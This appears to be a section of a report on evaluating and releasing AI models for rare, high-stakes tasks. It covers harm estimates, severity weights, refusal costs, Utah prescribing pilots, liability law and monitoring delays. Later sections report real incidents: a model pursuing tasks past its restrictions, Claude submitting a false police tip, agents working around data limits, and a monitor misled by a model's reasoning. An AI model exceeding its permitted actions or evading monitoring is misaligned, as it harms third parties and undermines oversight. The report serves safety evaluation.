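Once an evaluator has failure rates for each stratum, one sum gives the expected harm. Let $N_h$ be the monthly sessions in stratum $h$, $p_h$ its serious failure rate and $w_h$ the harm weight of one failure. The subscript $u$ marks tasks that are on no list. The expected harm is

$$R = \sum_h N_h\,p_h\,w_h + N_u\,p_u\,w_u$$

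In the example deployment, the three strata have 95, 490 and 100 serious failures a month. Their total weighted harm is 104,995, about 95% of which comes from 0.1% of sessions.

The term for unlisted tasks is much less certain. An evaluator can estimate $N_u$ from the missing mass, but nobody can measure the failure rate or severity of unidentified tasks. In the earlier example, 15,000 sessions a month involved tasks on neither the usage list nor the outside lists. If those tasks resemble the specialised stratum, they add 150 to the total. If they resemble the high-stakes stratum, they add 150,000, more than everything else combined. A middle guess, with 6% of the sessions high-stakes and the rest specialised, adds about 9,000.

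The evaluator should report this term on its own line, as a range, because including it in the total would make a guess look like a measurement. The evaluator also has to remove the unlisted sessions from the strata to avoid counting them twice. This hardly matters if they were counted as common tasks, since 15,000 common sessions add only 0.15 to the sum.

### What survives upper bounds and different weights

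An evaluator has to estimate the true failure rates from test results. Suppose the 20,000 tests follow the design that sets a minimum number for each task, and the results match the true rates as closely as possible, with no failures on common tasks, three on specialised tasks and 150 on high-stakes tasks. A random sample of the same size would typically contain one failure on a specialised task and no others. The table gives the 95% upper bounds for both designs.

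| Stratum | True failures a month | Upper bound, minimum per task | Weighted | Upper bound, random sample | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95 | 17,800 | 17,800 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Specialised | 490 | 1,120 | 11,200 | 2,370 | 23,700 |
| High-stakes rare | 100 | 115 | 115,000 | 1,390 | 1,390,000 |
| Total | 685 | | 144,000 | | 1,415,000 |

With the minimum number of tests per task, the evaluator can conclude that the high-stakes stratum is the largest source of harm. Even with the high-stakes failure rate at its 95% lower bound and the other two rates at their upper bounds, the stratum accounts for about 75% of the harm. The evaluator can't conclude this from the random sample, because 20 high-stakes tests without a failure are consistent with anything from no harm to 13 times the true total.

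Ranking by upper bound reverses the order of the other two strata. Specialised tasks cause about 50 times as much harm as common ones, but their upper bound is lower. The bound for common tasks is high mostly because they had only 1,600 tests for 9.5 million sessions, and more tests would lower it.

An evaluator can guarantee a 95% bound on the total by adding up a 98.3% bound for each of the three strata. This raises the 3 in the 3/n rule to about 4.1. Adding up three 95% bounds isn't enough, because each has its own chance of being too low.

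Changing the harm weights has a larger effect:

| Weights (common, specialised, high-stakes) | Weighted harm a month | Share from specialised tasks | Share from high-stakes tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 1,000 | 104,995 | 5% | 95% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 14,995 | 33% | 67% |
| 1, 100, 1,000 | 149,095 | 33% | 67% |
| 1, 10, 10 | 5,995 | 82% | 17% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 685 | 72% | 15% |

The 95% figure depends on the weights, and in the last two rows the high-stakes stratum isn't the largest source of harm. But in every row, a high-stakes session carries more expected harm than a session from any other stratum. Even with equal weights, its risk is ten times that of a specialised session. So if a safeguard costs the same for every session it covers, the high-stakes tasks are the best place to start under all five sets of weights.

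### The objection that severity numbers are invented

The weight of 1,000 is a guess, and another evaluator might choose 100 or 10,000 with equally good reasons. Multiplying that guess by a carefully measured failure rate makes the result look more precise than it is. A developer could also pick weights after seeing the test results to bring the total below its own limit.

The usual reply is that every release decision implies some judgement of severity, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose the developer could have specialists approve every answer in the high-stakes stratum before users see it. At ten minutes for each of 10,000 answers, this would take about 1,670 hours a month, or $167,000 at $100 an hour. If the specialists caught 90 of the 100 failures, preventing each one would cost about $1,850. A developer that rejects the plan purely because of its cost is acting as though preventing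 a serious failure is worth less than $1,850. If one failure in 100 leads to an injury, the developer is acting as though preventing an injury is worth less than $185,000.

This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't justify any particular weight. Rejecting the plan sets only an upper limit on the implied value, and accepting it sets only a lower limit. A single weight also hides differences in severity within a stratum. If most high-stakes failures could cause minor burns and a few could kill several people, the average severity describes neither group well.

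Evaluators should therefore set the weights before seeing any results, report the unweighted failures at each severity level, and repeat the calculation with weights ten times higher and ten times lower. If the decision is the same each time, the exact weights don't matter. If it changes, the people responsible for the release need to know that their decision depends on a judgement about severity, which further testing can't settle.

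### Five ways to handle a poorly tested task

A developer can release a model and decide separately how it should handle a poorly tested task. The developer can let the model answer normally, add a warning, require an expert's approval, remove some of the model's tools, or have the model refuse. The table compares these options for the chemist's 100 monthly sessions, using invented figures for how people respond.

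| Option | Assumption | Dangerous procedures left a month | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Chemists follow the answer | 2 | None to the developer |
| Warn | Half of the chemists ask an experienced colleague, who catches 90% of the failures | 1.1 | Users ignore warnings that appear too often |
| Require expert approval | The expert catches 90% of the failures | 0.2 | 17 hours of expert time, and a delay for users |
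| Restrict tools | The model can advise but can't operate equipment | 2, but a person reads each one first | The model can't finish some jobs |
| Refuse | 70 chemists ask a colleague and 30 improvise | 3.1 | Users lose the good answers too |

Refusing is the most dangerous option in this example. The calculation assumes that a colleague's advice is dangerous one time in 500 and improvising one time in ten, so the 70 chemists who ask a colleague end up with an average of 0.14 dangerous procedures and the 30 who improvise with three. On these figures, refusing reduces the danger only if fewer than about 18 of the 100 chemists improvise. A developer that counts only the model's own failures would record none of these dangerous procedures.

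The developer therefore needs to find out what help people have if the model refuses. A graduate student in a large department can probably ask a safety officer down the corridor, while someone working alone in a small firm may have nobody to ask. A refusal that explains why the transfer is dangerous, tells the user not to start and names the kind of person to contact is much better than one that just ends the conversation.

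Medicine offers the clearest real examples of how refusing can do harm. In a Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Fortune (2026) reports that state officials see it as a way to cut costs, prevent lapses in medication and relieve rural clinicians. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* likewise describes provider shortages and cost as the barriers the pilot is meant to address. If a patient with diabetes can't get an appointment before their tablets run out, refusing to renew the prescription can harm them, even though the refusal looks safe in a test report.

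Access alone doesn't justify allowing a task, however. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in an April 2026 letter. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed it. Both sides still need to know how often the system makes a dangerous renewal and how often patients come to harm because nobody renews their prescription in time.

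Restricting tools is most useful for agents. It stops a wrong instruction from going straight to a laboratory robot, though it doesn't improve the chemist's instructions. The developer can remove the tool or require a person to confirm any irreversible step. Confirmation protects less if the agent asks for it fifty times a day, because people will start approving requests without reading them.

Every option except allowing the task for everyone needs a way to recognise the task. The classifier used earlier to screen the traffic finds 90 of the chemist's 100 sessions and wrongly flags about 1,000 others. If the model refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 11 harmless requests for each real one. With expert approval, the specialist could dismiss each false alarm in about a minute, which would add about 17 hours of work a month. None of these limits would apply to the ten missed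 sessions, so a developer shouldn't assume that a limit reduces the risk by more than the classifier's detection rate, which is 90% here.

On these assumptions, expert approval is the best choice for the chemist's task, because there are few sessions and a failure could be severe. It also produces evidence, since a specialist who approves answers for six weeks will have graded about 135 real requests, nearly as many as the 150 tests the evaluator had trouble collecting. Users must agree to let someone read their requests. The developer should keep the original answers so that the specialist's corrections don't hide the model's failures.

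### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 shows how a developer can relax expert approval in stages. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes Nolla Health's AI system, which prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne based on photographs and health information that patients upload. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each recommendation before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, physicians review the prescriptions after the system issues them. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) instead reports that the second stage runs up to the 500th prescription, and adds that doctors will continue to check a sample after that.

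The patient numbers are small for a statistical test. If physicians found no serious failures among the first 100 patients, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious failures. After 600 patients without one, the bound would be 0.5%. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. If all of those had passed and resembled real patients, they would support a bound of about 0.03%, and the first 600 patients would barely lower it. The live reviews are mainly useful for checking whether the test cases resemble real patients, who may take poor photographs or leave out part of their medical history.

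The pilot also limits the harm from failures, however often they occur. The system handles only topical treatments, and KSL reports that clinicians take over for other medication and for patients who aren't improving. Patients check in every week, so a treatment that irritates someone's skin should be noticed fairly soon. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards makes sense for this kind of harm, but much less for the chemist, who might start the transfer within minutes of reading the answer.

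Doctronic's renewal pilot has longer stages. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI. If they found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after both. Longer stages seem appropriate, since a mistake with blood pressure medication can do more harm than one with an acne cream.

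A general model is harder to release this way because its developer doesn't know in advance which task the next user will bring. But the worked deployment has only 100 high-stakes rare tasks, and reviewing the first 100 sessions of each would take about 1,670 hours, which is feasible for a large developer. Doing the same for the 1,700 specialised tasks would take about 28,000 hours. If the model fails at a task one time in 50, there is still a 13% chance that 100 reviews will find no failures. The developer should therefore base the length of each stage on the failure rate it needs to rule out.

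### Who answers for uses nobody intended

Much of the law on AI products depends on what their makers intended. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients or screening job applicants. If a hospital sorts emergency patients with a general AI system that isn't sold for high-risk uses, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider of a high-risk system. The hospital then has to manage the system's risks and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider must normally cooperate, but it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

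Developers of general models have a separate duty to tell regulators, and the companies that build on their models, what the models can do. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are harms that arise from advanced capabilities and could spread on a large scale. The code of practice for general models gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It names four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, that are very different from ordinary accidents in specialist work.

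These two sets of duties probably don't cover the chemist's question. Advice on moving a reactive liquid isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and a fire in one laboratory isn't a systemic risk. A developer could therefore meet its main obligations under the Act without testing its model on the task.

An injured chemist might still have a claim for compensation. The AI Act doesn't settle that question, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it considers how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. A developer whose logs contain 100 such questions a month would have trouble arguing that it couldn't have foreseen them.

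In the United States, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from labels, advertising and how the company sells the product. A company that sells a general model as an office assistant usually isn't selling a medical device, even if many customers ask it about their rashes. If the company advertised the same model for diagnosing rashes, it might need FDA authorisation. The law exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions, provided they can check the basis of each recommendation themselves. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

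The FDA doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine. A doctor who prescribes a wrong dose suggested by a general model would answer to a licensing board, and perhaps to a court. When a patient asks the model directly, there is no doctor to hold responsible, and whether the developer owes compensation depends largely on state law.

Utah's pilots assign responsibility more clearly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the field. An agreement to do this can include restitution to users and civil fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The Utah Department of Commerce stresses that an agreement doesn't mean the state endorses the technology. This arrangement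 works because a known company has asked permission to do a known task, which doesn't happen when people bring a rare task to a general model on their own.

### How long a failure takes to show

Monitoring can find failures that testing missed, but it may take years to find one on a rare task. Suppose a task has $N$ sessions a month and a failure rate of $p$, and the developer detects a fraction $d$ of the failures. The chance of detecting at least one within $t$ months is about

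$$1 - e^{-Npdt}$$

The average wait for the first detection is $1/(Npd)$ months, and it takes about three times as long to reach a 95% chance. The chemist's task has two serious failures a month, which gives these results:

| How the developer looks for failures | Share detected | Average wait | Wait for a 95% chance | Average failures by the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades a random 1% of all sessions and catches 90% of failures | 0.9% | 4.6 years | 14 years | 111 |
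| Relies on users, who report one failure in 20 | 5% | 10 months | 2.5 years | 20 |
| Finds 90% of the chemist's sessions, grades them all and catches 90% of failures | 81% | 19 days | 8 weeks | 1.2 |

The last column doesn't depend on how common the task is. If a developer detects one failure in 20, an average of 20 will happen by the time it detects the first. When the task is rare, those failures just take longer to accumulate. To reduce the number of people exposed, the developer has to detect a larger share of the failures.

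A lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. The chemist's task has 1,200 sessions a year. If users report one failure in 20, a year without reports is equivalent to only 60 clean tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 5%, or 2.5 times the true rate. Users may also fail to report a dangerous answer because they don't realise it was wrong.

Legal reporting deadlines don't help while a failure goes unnoticed. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if someone has died.

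### Failures that the developers' tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release that revealed a problem existing tests had missed. OpenAI had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and first allowed limited use by its own staff, under monitoring. The model sometimes kept pursuing a task past restrictions that would have stopped earlier models. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that checks whole sessions, because a series of steps can lead to an unacceptable result even when each step looks harmless.

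OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention after several weeks. This episode is good evidence for starting with a small group of users and keeping the ability to stop, but weaker evidence that the new safeguards will catch unfamiliar problems, since the replay used situations OpenAI already knew about. The company concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

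Limited internal use also reveals only problems that arise in employees' own work. OpenAI's staff could expose a fault that appears in long software projects, but they probably wouldn't ask how to transfer a liquid that ignites in air. A developer worried about chemistry would need chemists among its first users.

Anthropic's experience shows how long an unintended action can go unnoticed. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several kinds of model behaviour on real websites, including working around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal in the cases it has found.

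On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It used the site's form to submit a message suggesting that it might have seen someone near the scene. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't discover this until 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police in early October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

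The police hadn't noticed either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the site had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, and that police found it in their records only after Anthropic contacted them. The spam filter kept the false tip from wasting an investigator's time, but it also meant nobody saw the message and complained. A developer that relies on outside complaints will miss many of the failures that someone else's safeguards stop.

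The model's instructions also had gaps. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. But according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions can be incomplete, just as a list of tasks can. When an agent visits random pages, it is safer to list what it may do and block everything else. Evaluators can also test the agent on copies of websites, so that a failure doesn't reach anyone.

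Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny also reports that the company's new tools blocked all the described cases in tests. That result has the same limitation as OpenAI's replay, because Anthropic already knew what the tools had to catch.

Searching old records can uncover incidents that live monitoring missed, if the search is wide enough. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier security incidents during testing. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January, was in transcripts that search had missed, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found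 the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This two-step method is affordable because the expensive review covers only about 2% of the records. It works well for actions that leave a recognisable trace, such as a web address. A dangerous omission in the chemist's instructions leaves none, so the first step would have to search for the task instead of the failure. The reviewing model can also be misled. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitoring methods would have missed the most worrying of the incidents, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

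### Adding new tasks to the list

A developer gets little from an incident report if it fixes only the failure described there. After the false police tip, for example, blocking the website involved would leave the model free to send a false report to a fire department or a child protection agency. The evaluator should add the broader task of submitting information to public authorities, search the logs for similar sessions to estimate how often the task comes up, and write tests for several kinds of authority. Some of those tests should stay out of the developer's training data so they can show whether a fix works beyond the original case.

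The evaluator should also look for new tasks that haven't yet caused an incident. Each month, they can check a fresh sample of sessions for categories that are new or have grown. If the chemist's task went from 100 sessions a month to 1,000 with the same failure rate, serious failures would rise from two to 20 a month, even though no test result had changed.

It helps to decide before release when to restrict a task again. For the chemist's task, the developer that grades every session it can find will detect about 1.6 failures a month. Suppose it requires expert approval whenever it detects five or more in a month. If the failure rate stays at one in 50, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 2.5% of months. If an update raises the rate to one in five, the rule is almost certain to trigger within the first month. A confirmed injury should trigger it immediately, whatever the count.

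The threshold has to suit how failures are detected. If the developer relied on user reports, and users reported one failure in 20, the same update would produce only about one report a month, and a rule that requires five reports would almost never take effect. For a task with so few reports, the developer should investigate the first one.
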